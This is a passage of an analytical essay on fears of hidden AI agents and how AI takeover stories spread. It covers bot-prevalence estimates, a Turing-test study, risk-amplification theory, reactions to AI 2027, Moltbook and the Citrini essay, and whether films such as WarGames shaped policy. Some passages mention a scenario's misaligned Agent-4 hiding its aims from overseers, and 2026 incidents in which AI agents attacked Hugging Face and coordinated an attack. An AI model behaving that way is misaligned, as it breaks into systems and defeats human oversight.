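- Accounts: Onur Varol and colleagues estimated in 2017 that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Twitter itself used to put false and spam accounts at under 5% of its daily users.

None of these figures shows that most of the people you meet online are machines. One person with a music generator can upload hundreds of tracks that nobody may listen to. Traffic figures include search engines, which index pages without talking to anyone. The account figures are the most relevant to the theory, but they predate ChatGPT, and the two estimates define the problem differently. Not every automated account is fake, since some bots just post weather warnings, and a paid propagandist can run a fake account by hand.

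An estimate of how common bots are also depends on the errors of whoever is counting. In the example with 100,000 accounts, the more suspicious reader flags 10,500 of them. If she takes that as her estimate, she will believe that 10.5% of accounts are agents, when the true figure is 1%. She can correct it if she knows her error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of agents caught − false-alarm rate)

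For her, this is (10.5% − 10%) ÷ (60% − 10%) = 1%. But the correction is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If she assumed 10% but the true rate were 9%, she would estimate the share at 1% when it was about 3%. Someone who scrolls through replies and decides that half of them "sound like a bot" doesn't know their own error rates, so they can't make this correction.

### Telling AI from people

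People may be quite bad at telling AI systems from humans. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

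Extra suspicion can't explain this result, because each participant had to choose one of the two as the human, however suspicious they were of both. The participants were relying on misleading signs, but they could still recognize some machines. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as the human only 23% of the time.

The test lasted five minutes, and the participants were talking to strangers. A friend who can ask about last summer has a much better chance of spotting an impostor. Participants also knew that exactly one of the two they talked to was a machine, while an internet user has to guess how common machines are. GPT-4.5 is an old model by now, so these results are better evidence of how well people could detect machines in early 2025 than of how well they can today.

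Many hidden-agent stories teach people to look for a lack of feeling, as Wilma does with her uncle in *Body Snatchers*. But a chatbot trained on human conversation can easily write warm, emotional messages, while a tired or shy person may sound flat. Someone who learned from the story to distrust flat replies might therefore trust the chatbot and accuse the person.

### What could count against the belief

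A belief in hidden agents is testable only if the believer can say in advance what they would expect to see if it were false. Several kinds of evidence could do this:

- A random sample. If researchers chose 500 accounts at random and confirmed independently that 480 belonged to real people, it would be hard to go on believing that most of the network was fake. A collection of accounts that already looked suspicious can't show this.
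- Known cases. Researchers can mix accounts they know to be human with bots they run themselves, and ask a self-appointed bot-hunter to sort them. If he calls half the humans bots, his other accusations deserve little weight.
- Evidence the agent doesn't control. Payment records, server logs and private messages did for investigators in 2026 roughly what letters did for Kell. If a thorough search of them finds no coordination, a large conspiracy becomes less likely.
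- Side effects. In Finney's novel, a travelling salesman complains that the town's shops have stopped ordering anything but the basics, because the duplicates no longer want much. If trade had been booming, Wilma would have had a reason to doubt her theory.

None of this can prove that there are no hidden agents. Le Queux's critics couldn't have proved that there were no spies either, and in fact there were a few. But they could have asked how many spies he expected a search to find, and whether he would change his mind if it found 20 instead of 5,000.

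Some precautions don't require anyone to identify the agent. The maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's test didn't have to know whether the people pressuring him were real. He only had to decide whether the code was bad, and that didn't depend on whether a human had written it.

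## How speculation about AI takeover spreads and is received

Newspaper readers in Edwardian Britain passed rumours of German spies to le Queux, who passed them to a government committee. By the time the rumours arrived, they looked like official statistics. The danger could come to seem larger along the way without anyone lying.

### How a warning grows or shrinks

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers a general account of why the public sometimes reacts strongly to hazards that experts consider minor. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 probably killed nobody, but it led to stricter rules, less use of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. Meanwhile, many people took little interest in radon, smoking or driving without a seat belt.

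The name comes from electronics. Everyone who passes on a warning is called a "station" and can strengthen or weaken it. Each station picks out part of the message, interprets it, and sends on a new version.

| Station | How it can strengthen a warning | How it can weaken one |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Lending it authority, or arguing in public until people conclude that nobody understands the hazard | Leaving a danger out of their assessment |
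| News media | Repeating and dramatising it | Neglecting dangers that are common and dull |
| Officials | Giving reassurance that sounds careless or evasive | Giving reassurance that people trust |
| Friends and colleagues | Passing on rumours and confirming each other's fears | Treating it as nothing to worry about |

People find a claim more believable when they hear it from several sources. But if ten newspapers all repeat one original report, the tenth adds no evidence. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which another team passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain of people, and the risk described in the message grew as people retold it.

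After the information has spread, people decide what it means. Kasperson and colleagues thought this depends heavily on an event's "signal value", or what it seems to reveal about the future. A train crash may kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause more alarm because it suggests that the operators don't understand or control their technology. Reactions can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, French cheesemakers expected to profit, but worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, whoever had made it.

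Warnings about AI takeover depend more than most warnings on the stations that relay them, because nobody has experienced a takeover. In *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, Kasperson (2012) considers minor radiation exposure an especially clear case of amplification, and people can't see radiation for themselves either.

An obvious weakness of the framework is that it can describe any outcome afterwards. If concern rises, its users can say the stations amplified the risk, and if concern falls, they can say the stations weakened it. Its inventors called it "fledgling" and weren't sure it would ever predict anything. According to an essay from the James Hutton Institute, people who use it often fail to say whether the risk has become "louder or riskier". The difference matters a great deal with AI because experts disagree about how large the risk is. There is therefore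 no agreed level from which to measure exaggeration, and an amplified warning may still understate the risk.

### The panic of 1938

On 30 October 1938, CBS radio broadcast Orson Welles's version of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's story of a Martian takeover. Part of it imitated the news bulletins that had been interrupting programmes during that autumn's war scare in Europe. The BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* quotes the next day's headlines, such as "Radio Fake Scares Nation".

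Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, lent academic support to the claim of a panic in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He estimated that six million people heard the programme and that about 1.2 million of them were frightened. Even on these figures, four in five listeners were not frightened, and some of those who were may have done no more than change the station. The audience may also have been smaller than he thought. Freethink mentions a ratings survey of 5,000 households in which only 2% were listening. Researchers working on the book checked stories of hospitals treating people for shock and found they were false, according to another Freethink article.

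*Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) uses archives to trace the origins of Cantril's book. CBS researcher Frank Stanton wrote a questionnaire on the night of the broadcast, and interviewers began using it the next morning. Herta Herzog then interviewed frightened listeners in depth. The team, which called the work the "Mass Hysteria Study", needed publishable results because its funding was coming up for renewal. Cantril received nearly all the credit. Pooley and Socolow say he insisted on a dramatic style and exaggerated the extent of the panic.

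Herzog's interviews with frightened listeners couldn't show how many people were frightened, but they could show why. She noticed that some listeners had checked the broadcast against other evidence, while others hadn't or had checked badly. Her colleague Paul Lazarsfeld thought this was far more interesting than the panic itself. It became the main finding of *The Invasion from Mars*, although most people who cite the book remember only the panic.

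The newspapers had a reason to exaggerate, since radio was taking their advertising. The media historian W. Joseph Campbell read dozens of their reports and says they were mostly anecdotes from many places, with little detail (Big Think, *Halloween’s Media Myth*). Stanton later recalled that most people never heard the programme and those who did took it as a prank (quoted by Poynter). He isn't a neutral witness either, because CBS expected to be blamed. Campbell (2010) takes a middle position, that some Americans were frightened but the overwhelming majority were not.

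Few people went on believing in the Martians after the 1938 radio play "The War of the Worlds", but millions came to believe speculation that the play had caused a nationwide panic. Reports of how people react to a story need checking as much as the story does, especially when those reporting the reaction stand to gain from it.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over the work of AI research. It is partly a hidden-agent story. Staff at a fictional company discover that a system called Agent-4 is misaligned. The scenario has two endings, depending on whether the company slows down.

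*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project's round-up of the response, says that almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks and that 166,000 watched one long interview. The authors appeared on programmes as different as the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. When Lawfare introduced them on its podcast, it acknowledged that some people had doubts about the speculative parts but said few could deny that the report had "struck a nerve".

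Scott Alexander, one of the authors, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that as the scenario spread, many readers seemed unaware of its technical supplements. He thinks these turn a "cool story" into a contribution to the debate. The authors' uncertainty was also easy to miss. In a reply to one critic, they suppose that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening and delaying AI. None appears in the most likely story because each is unlikely, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The authors' median forecast was therefore later than the dates in their story, though only the earlier date appears in the title.

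Critics mostly attacked particular steps in the plot:

- Steve Newman, a technology writer, objected to the predicted speed. The authors thought that reaching superintelligence might take a century of ordinary research, which AI would compress into about a year. If AI couldn't speed up just 5% of that work, it would still take five years. Ryan Greenblatt replied that the systems in the scenario are better than the best humans at every part of the job, but he agreed that a shortage of computing power could slow them down.
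- Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argued that one side becomes enormously more capable while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet the same scenario expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.
- Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which could foresee being caught, lets people lock its shared memory without a fight. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, called this a good objection. He had thought of it before publication and left the plot as it was, partly because Agent-4 might be much better at research than at politics.

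These exchanges improved the debate for anyone who followed them, and some critics made bets with the authors. But nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after, so we don't know how many changed their minds. One admirer commented under the round-up that he had shared the scenario with a number of people because it matched what he had been thinking for two years. If he is typical, the people who shared it most widely already agreed with it.

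The authors didn't expect mass alarm. They predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, even after AI systems had become capable hackers. Max Harms, the novelist who defends the persuasive power of fiction, also thought the public wouldn't take AI seriously, even after seeing very advanced models.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used fiction differently in their September 2025 book. Most of the book is argument, but the middle section tells an invented story about an AI system that escapes human control and destroys humanity. They use the story to make the argument easier to picture, as Harms recommends.

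In a review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that a book like this was still needed because most people had never encountered the argument for AI danger at length. He compared them to people who "know" the *Odyssey* without having read a line of it. He thought giving tens of thousands of people several chapters of argument was clearly worthwhile.

Tens of thousands of readers is a lot for a book about AI, but 50,000 Americans would be only about one adult in five thousand. Far more people will have come across the title, which states the book's conclusion in six words and gives none of the reasons for it. This may be good publicity, but someone who knows only the title has no argument to check. El Louadi's complaint that the book makes disaster seem almost certain applies more strongly to the title than to the chapters.

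There is little evidence of what the book changed. Americans' concern about extinction rose between 2025 and 2026, but so did the number of incidents and of warnings from inside AI companies.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents only, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some of them appeared to have founded a religion about crustaceans, invented a private language and written manifestos on the end of humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called the activity on the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" things he had seen.

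News coverage could be alarming and sceptical in the same article. The full headline of *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) includes the claim that the agents "plot to overthrow humans", but Huamani opens by noting that some people seemed to be hijacking the site and pretending to be AI. Anyone who shared only the headline spread the claim of a plot without this reason to doubt it.

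Later findings supported the doubt. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found that a person could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced several of the most popular screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that never existed. Stewart's institute warns of AI takeover, so the story he was correcting might have helped his own cause, which makes him a more convincing witness than CBS or the newspapers were in 1938.

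Li tried to measure how much of the activity was human. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

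Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena Li studied began with a clearly autonomous agent. The site's 44-hour shutdown provided a check on the measure, because a person had to log each agent in again afterwards. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents active in the first six hours after the site reopened, compared with 36.9% overall, as we would expect if people were watching those agents closely.

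Li's method of inferring human involvement from irregular posting times is clever but indirect. Li expected promotional language and details of the owners' accounts to correlate with irregular posting, but neither did. Irregular timing also can't show who wrote a post, because a person might tell an agent to post something and leave the content to the agent. Citizen Digital suggests that real agents may have been copying ideas from their training text. There is good evidence that the posts were partly the work of humans, but not that they were entirely faked.

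Corrections reached the popular press. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* repeated *MIT Technology Review*'s description of the site as "AI theater". Nobody seems to have measured how many people who saw the screenshots also saw the corrections. People who saw the corrections may have learned to laugh at stories of AI agents conspiring on message boards, though less than six months later OpenAI's agents used a message board to coordinate a real attack.

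### The Citrini essay

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Sunday 22 February 2026. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, in which AI agents have replaced so many office workers that spending has collapsed, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, has fallen 38% from its peak, but no machine seizes power. Citrini describes it in the opening as "a scenario, not a prediction". The essay is useful here because its readers could act on it within hours, and their actions left a record.

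The public was already primed for the Citrini essay. According to Fortune (2026), an essay from earlier that month in which the AI executive Matt Shumer told office workers to be afraid had 85 million views on X. ForkLog put the Citrini essay at 24.4 million views soon after it appeared. These counts include repeat views and people who scrolled past, so they don't show how many people read all 7,000 words of the Citrini essay.

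Share prices fell on the Monday. The figures below come from City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*, Newsmax's *'AI Doomsday' Report Sparks Job Loss Fears* (2026) and Financial Express's *IBM plummets 13% in biggest one-day drop since 2000*.

| Shares | Fall on 23 February | Causes that reporters suggested |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1% | New tariffs and fears about AI |
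| DoorDash | 6.6% | The essay called it a "poster child" for disruption |
| American Express | 7% | The essay named it |
| IBM | 13.2% | Anthropic announced a tool for updating old banking software |

Commentators disagreed about the main cause of the market's fall. DePorre (2026) blamed the essay, while Towfighi (2026), in *Dow sinks as tariff uncertainty and AI disruption fears roil markets*, put President Trump's new 15% tariff first. Another columnist, at TheStreet Pro, complained that the financial media had spent most of the day on tariffs even though fear of AI did more damage. Newsmax, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, opened by saying that it took only an essay to bring the market down and didn't mention the tariffs until much later.

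The best evidence for the essay's influence is that shares in companies it named fell much further than the market. Tariffs alone don't easily explain why a food-delivery company lost 6.6%. But Citrini chose companies that looked vulnerable to AI, so their shares would probably have fallen on any bad news about AI, including Anthropic's announcement. Reporters were also more likely to mention the named companies that fell a long way than any that didn't. A fair test would compare every company in the essay with similar companies that Citrini left out.

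A fall in prices is also weaker evidence of belief than it seems. Even if the essay caused the whole 1% drop in the S&P 500, investors who thought the scenario would cut share prices by 38% would have had to raise its probability by less than three percentage points (1 ÷ 38). A trader who thought the essay was nonsense might also sell because she expected other people to panic.

The essay quickly drew rebuttals. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm accused the essay's admirers of not understanding basic economics. According to GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026), Citrini's founder would never have released the essay for free if he had known it could move the market.

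Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Retellings can easily drop the word "partly", because a story that crashed the stock market makes better news than a bad day with several causes, just as a nation in panic made better news in 1938 than a few frightened listeners. Stock prices fell again on 14 September 2026 amid worries about AI safety. Venema (2026), in *Stocks Slip on AI Safety Worries, Rising Oil Prices*, again found more than one cause, including higher energy costs and Treasury yields.

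### The Terminator in the news

By then reporters had real incidents to write about, and films were an obvious way to help many readers imagine them. On 26 July, ten days after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, the Associated Press published a guide to films about AI, which appeared as ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026). The guide jokes that AI is taking over the world only metaphorically, "for now, at least", and calls *The Terminator* "the prophecy of Arnold". It also quotes the film's director, James Cameron, as saying "recently" that he had warned everyone in 1984. Cameron said this in 2023, and the guide also refers to actors on strike, as Hollywood's actors were that year. The agency seems to have reused an old list, which suggests that film comparisons appear whenever AI is in the news, whatever the event.

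In September, after more warnings from people inside AI companies, three journalists discussed the subject in NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*. Scott Detrow said that James Cameron and Arnold Schwarzenegger had already explained what happens if you give AI too much power, but that he didn't think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear weapons. Geoff Brumfiel compared HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to systems that behave in ways their makers didn't intend. The film that scared him most was *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young man's trust and leaves him to die. He said that viewers realise at the end that they never knew what the robot was thinking, and that the messages of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had given him the same feeling.

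Brumfiel's comparison to *Ex Machina* was more informative for listeners than Detrow's to *The Terminator*, because *Ex Machina* raises the problem of judging a system by its behaviour when its aims are hidden, which is close to what worries researchers. *The Terminator* mainly suggests that the story ends in nuclear war, which nobody had seen any sign of.

It isn't clear whether such comparisons make people take an incident more seriously. Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing a symbol might be the most powerful way to strengthen or weaken a message, so their framework allows either result. A film might raise an incident's signal value by making a break-in at a software company seem like the start of something much worse, but it might also make a strange event feel familiar and slightly silly. The NPR presenters reacted in both ways. They were plainly uneasy, but Brumfiel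 said AI at least had one advantage over nuclear weapons, since he could ask it about his dog, and they laughed about the physics of *The Matrix*.

No published study seems to have tested this with the incidents of 2026, and the older evidence is mixed. Neither Bingaman's pictures of film villains nor Carpenter's reminder of *The Terminator* had a significant effect by itself, but fear of ridicule kept disarmament groups away from autonomous weapons for years. The polls of autumn 2026 can't settle the question because respondents were hearing about the incidents, the resignations and the films at the same time.

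A fairly cheap experiment could test how film comparisons affect readers. Researchers could give people one of three versions of the same report of the Hugging Face attack, either with no mention of a film, with a comparison to *The Terminator*, or with a comparison to *Ex Machina*. They should then ask how serious the attack was and what the agents had been trying to do. If people who read the *Terminator* version were more worried but also more likely to answer "start a war", the comparison would have raised their concern while misleading them about the agents' goal.

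## Have stories moved governments?

We have to rely on records and witnesses to judge whether a story has moved a government, because researchers can't randomly assign presidents to watch films. In the most famous example, which opens Harms's essay, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a teenager who hacks into a military computer, and his administration then changed its policy on computer security. If such accounts are accurate, a story that hardly affects ordinary viewers could still matter a great deal by influencing a president.

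### What would count as proof

A convincing case has four parts:

1. The leader saw or read the work.
2. A decision on the same subject followed.
3. Records or witnesses connect the decision with the work.
4. The decision was not already under way.

An official's familiarity with a story proves little by itself about the story's effect on policy. Harms writes that Reagan loved *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a film about an alien visitor. More than once, he suggested to Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and to Colin Powell, an American general, that an alien invasion could bring their two countries together. The film had obviously stayed with him, but it's hard to name a decision that came of it. Similarly, an official who mentions *The Terminator* at a hearing on AI shows only that he has heard of the film.

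Adding the second part helps less than it might seem to, because governments make decisions all the time. Suppose a president watches 20 films about real dangers, and for each danger his government has a 30% chance of making some related decision within fifteen months, whatever he watches. On average, six of the films will seem to have led to a decision.

The fourth part is the hardest to establish, but dates can sometimes rule a claim out. The Washington Times (2018) links *WarGames* to Reagan's support for the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, but he had announced that plan nearly three months before he saw the film. A story can still speed up or enlarge a decision that is already under way, even if it didn't cause that decision.

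### WarGames and the computer-security directive

The journalist Fred Kaplan gives the fullest account of the *WarGames* case in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened, and the Reagan Library's list of his screenings confirms the date. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles and arms talks, he put down his notes and described the plot at length. Some members of Congress at the meeting tried not to smile. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?"

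A week later, Vessey answered that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Memos, studies and meetings followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

This meets the first two parts of the standard and, if Kaplan is right, the third. His account names the people involved and gives dates, which other historians can check. The many retellings add little to it. MEL Magazine's version relies on Kaplan's book, and Harms writes that Reagan ordered "a full national security review", whereas Kaplan says he asked a question. The Associated Press's guide to AI films, which seems to date from 2023 and was also published by WTOP, presents the film's influence as settled fact.

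It is less clear whether the directive was already under way. Officials already knew about the danger. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned that someone who broke into one part of a shared network could get into the rest. Late in Jimmy Carter's presidency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, set up a Computer Security Center. The CIA's *Uniform Safeguards for Protection of "Critical Systems" Processing Intelligence Information* (1984) refers to a policy on the security of intelligence held in computers and networks from January 1983, five months before Reagan saw the film.

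The most useful evidence is the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft of the directive with an internal note attached. According to the note, dated 7 September 1983, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite Carter's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question.

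NSDD-145 was therefore a revision of an older policy. But according to the note, the draft significantly changed the policy's scope by covering computers as well as telecommunications. We would expect this addition from a group that *WarGames* had prompted, but also from the NSA, which prepared the draft and already had a centre for computer security. The note doesn't give de Graffenreid's reason for convening the group. The case that the film prompted the revision would be much weaker if a memo from before June 1983 proposed the same changes, and nearly settled if a memo to the group cited the president's question.

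A later draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, gives the spread of new technology and the threat from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and criminals as reasons for the policy. It doesn't mention *WarGames*, but this is weak evidence against the film's influence, because officials would be unlikely to cite a film in a presidential directive.

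Ware also contributed to the film. In 1980 its screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked him whether an outsider could reach a military computer by telephone. Ware, who had helped design the software for that computer, told them that the machine was supposed to be closed, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. The best argument for the film's importance is that it brought his warning to the president, sixteen years after he first gave it. The government's experts already knew of the danger, but it seems to have been new to Reagan.

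The film had much less influence on what the government did about the danger. Vessey's staff had passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who dealt with the NSA. Latham drafted the directive, which put the NSA, where he had once worked, in charge of securing the country's computers and made the holder of his own post chairman of a new committee. Nothing in *WarGames* suggests these arrangements, and Congress soon undid some of them. According to EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, the act limited the NSA to technical help with securing civilian government systems.

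Harms also credits the film with the first federal laws against hacking. Congress did pass such a law in 1984, but it had been examining computer crime for about ten years by then.

The later history counts against the idea that stories have a lasting effect. When hackers broke into real government systems about a dozen years later, senior officials were shocked. Kaplan says they had forgotten NSDD-145 or never known about it. Some of them must have seen *WarGames*, but it evidently hadn't prepared them.

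### The Day After and arms control

Reagan's reaction to *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas, is better documented. He watched a tape at Camp David on 10 October 1983, about six weeks before ABC broadcast the film. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he called it "very effective" and said it had left him "greatly depressed".

*When can Fiction Change the World?* says the film made Reagan more opposed to nuclear weapons, while Gizmodo says he thought it vindicated his tough policy towards the Soviet Union. His diary fits Gizmodo's account better. In it, he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. He already believed in deterrence, so the film seems to have strengthened his desire to prevent nuclear war without changing his mind about how to do it.

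Reagan's immediate policy didn't change either. According to the notes accompanying his diary, the Soviet Union left talks in Geneva on intermediate-range missiles three days after the broadcast because the United States still planned to put new missiles in Western Europe. In 1987, four years after Reagan saw the film, he and Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing missiles of this kind, but arms control talks were already under way in Geneva when he saw it.

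There are other explanations for Reagan's change of approach. He could have learned how terrible a nuclear war would be from official briefings, without the television film. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes an outline for a top-secret presidential briefing, linked to a 1982 military exercise. The outline included an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if the country had no civil defence.

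In early November 1983, between Reagan's viewing of the film and its broadcast, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer that simulated a nuclear attack. The Nation's *Standing on the Brink* says the Soviet Union put nuclear-capable bombers on unusual levels of alert, and that Western leaders were largely unaware of this at the time. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that when Reagan later considered the intelligence on the war scare, he wrote that the Soviets might be "scared of us" and that he wanted to discuss it with them face to face. This links his wish for talks to intelligence reports much more directly than his October diary links it to the film. Kaplan adds a third cause, Gorbachev's rise to power during Reagan's second term.

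These explanations don't rule out a small role for the film. A president who had recently seen Kansas destroyed on screen may have taken reports of a war scare more seriously. But nobody can measure that effect from his diary, and he might have reacted the same way without the film.

The film could also have influenced the government through voters. The notes accompanying Reagan's diary for the day of the broadcast say that about 100 million Americans watched it. That was more than two in five of the population, but the size of the audience doesn't show how many viewers changed their minds or whether politicians responded to them. *When can Fiction Change the World?* suggests that the film's makers helped their cause by avoiding party politics, since Republicans could treat it as a sincere warning instead of an attack. This may explain why Reagan was willing to be moved by it, though he wondered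 whether it would help the "anti nukes".

### Contagion and the vaccine order

The evidence that *Contagion* moved a government is much weaker. A commenter on Harms's essay writes that Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the COVID-19 pandemic, ordered 100 million doses of vaccine instead of 30 million because of the film. The commenter cites a social media post by the radio station LBC.

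One advantage of this claim over the stories about Reagan is that it includes a figure for what would have happened without the film. If it is accurate, *Contagion* accounted for 70 million doses. Researchers could check this by looking at what officials proposed before Hancock intervened.

But any minister who wanted to vaccinate every adult would have reached the larger number without *Contagion*. Britain has a little over 50 million adults, so two doses each come to slightly more than 100 million. The film might still have made the minister think about shortages, or given him a good way to explain the order afterwards. Either way, he was deciding how much vaccine to buy during a pandemic that had already begun, so the film can't have alerted him to the danger.

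### Mission: Impossible and Biden's order on AI

In the most relevant case for AI takeover, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine, before he signed his executive order on AI. According to *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the signing, he saw the film one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

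Reed's remark was partly a joke, and its first half implies that Biden was already concerned about AI before he saw the film. Later accounts left this out. Two days after the order, Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" it. The A.V. Club's headline was *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*. In 2025, Harms wrote that Biden had reportedly grown concerned about AI after watching the film.

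Boak and O'Brien's report also shows that much work on AI policy was already under way. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet had each devoted two meetings to AI. In June 2023, before the film reached cinemas, he met civil society groups in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. The government had obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, civil rights groups were pressing for rules, and the European Union was finishing its own. Klare (2023), in *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety*, describes the order as a response to public anxiety after the release of ChatGPT and similar programs.

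The report does connect one part of the order with AI fakes Biden had seen or heard about, rather than with the film. Aides had shown him fake images of himself and his dog, and he had heard how a program could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The possibility of such fakes led him to give priority to labelling AI-generated material. He was especially worried that criminals would phone older people using the cloned voice of someone they loved. This fits the view that real technology, not fiction, is behind much of the concern about AI.

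The order also required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, which is closer to the problem in the film. But Reed didn't say the film influenced this or any other part of the order.

### Urgency for a known danger

The table applies the four-part standard to all four cases.

| Film and decision | Leader saw it | Decision followed | Evidence of a connection | Not already under way |
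|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* and NSDD-145 | Yes | Yes, after 15 months | Good, if Kaplan's account is right | Unclear, since officials were revising an older policy |
| *The Day After* and arms control | Yes | Yes, after four years | Only to Reagan's mood and his belief in deterrence | No |
| *Contagion* and vaccine orders | Apparently | Yes | A reader's comment with a link to a radio station's post | No, but the film may have affected the size of the order |
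| *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's order | Yes | Yes | Only to Biden's level of worry | No |

In every case, government experts knew about the danger before the film came to the leader's attention. If the films had any influence, it was to make a leader feel that a known danger was urgent. This is still useful, because a president gets more warnings than he can read, and a film may prompt him to ask about a subject that officials have failed to interest him in for years.

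Of these stories, *WarGames* comes closest to alerting a government to a new danger. Reagan asked whether the film's events could happen instead of treating it as evidence, and someone who knew the answer replied within a week. The British ministers who approved the Secret Service Bureau in 1909 felt a similar urgency, but they accepted reports of spies that came partly from a novelist and his readers. A story can make a leader pay attention to a real danger or an imaginary one, so the result depends on whether someone competent checks that the danger is real.

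Leaders also seem more receptive to stories that suit them. *When can Fiction Change the World?* cites research on the thriller writer Tom Clancy by Paul Musgrave, a political scientist who helped propose the idea of "synthetic experiences". Clancy opposed preventive wars, and he had much less influence on Republican policymakers once George W. Bush's administration came to favour such wars. If fiction could easily change policy, he should have been able to restrain people who already admired his books.

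Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* may be a better example of fiction bringing a danger to light. The same essay describes how Theodore Roosevelt supposedly stared in disgust at his breakfast sausage after reading this novel about the meat industry, and how a food safety law followed within a year. But inspectors could visit the factories Sinclair wrote about, which they can't do with a takeover that hasn't happened. By 2026 officials could at least read reports of real AI agents that had broken into computer systems, and a leader who has read those reports has less to learn from a film than Reagan did in 1983.

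### Why the famous cases mislead

Reagan watched many films that had no known effect on policy. The Reagan Library lists about 360 screenings in eight years, some of them repeats. In September 1984, ten days before he signed NSDD-145, he watched *Red Dawn*, in which Soviet and allied troops invade the United States. In 1986 he watched *Short Circuit*, about a military robot that comes to life and runs away.

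Even if *WarGames* deserves full credit for NSDD-145, that is one directive from about 360 screenings, or roughly 0.3%. This rate understates the influence of films about danger, because the total includes comedies such as *Tootsie* and *Crocodile Dundee*, which were never likely to lead to a security directive. If only 20 of the films showed a danger a president could act on, the rate would be 5%. Both rates are much lower than a list of successes would suggest.

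The library's list is also incomplete. It leaves out *The Day After* and the Errol Flynn film about Robin Hood that Reagan says in his diary he watched on the afternoon of the broadcast.

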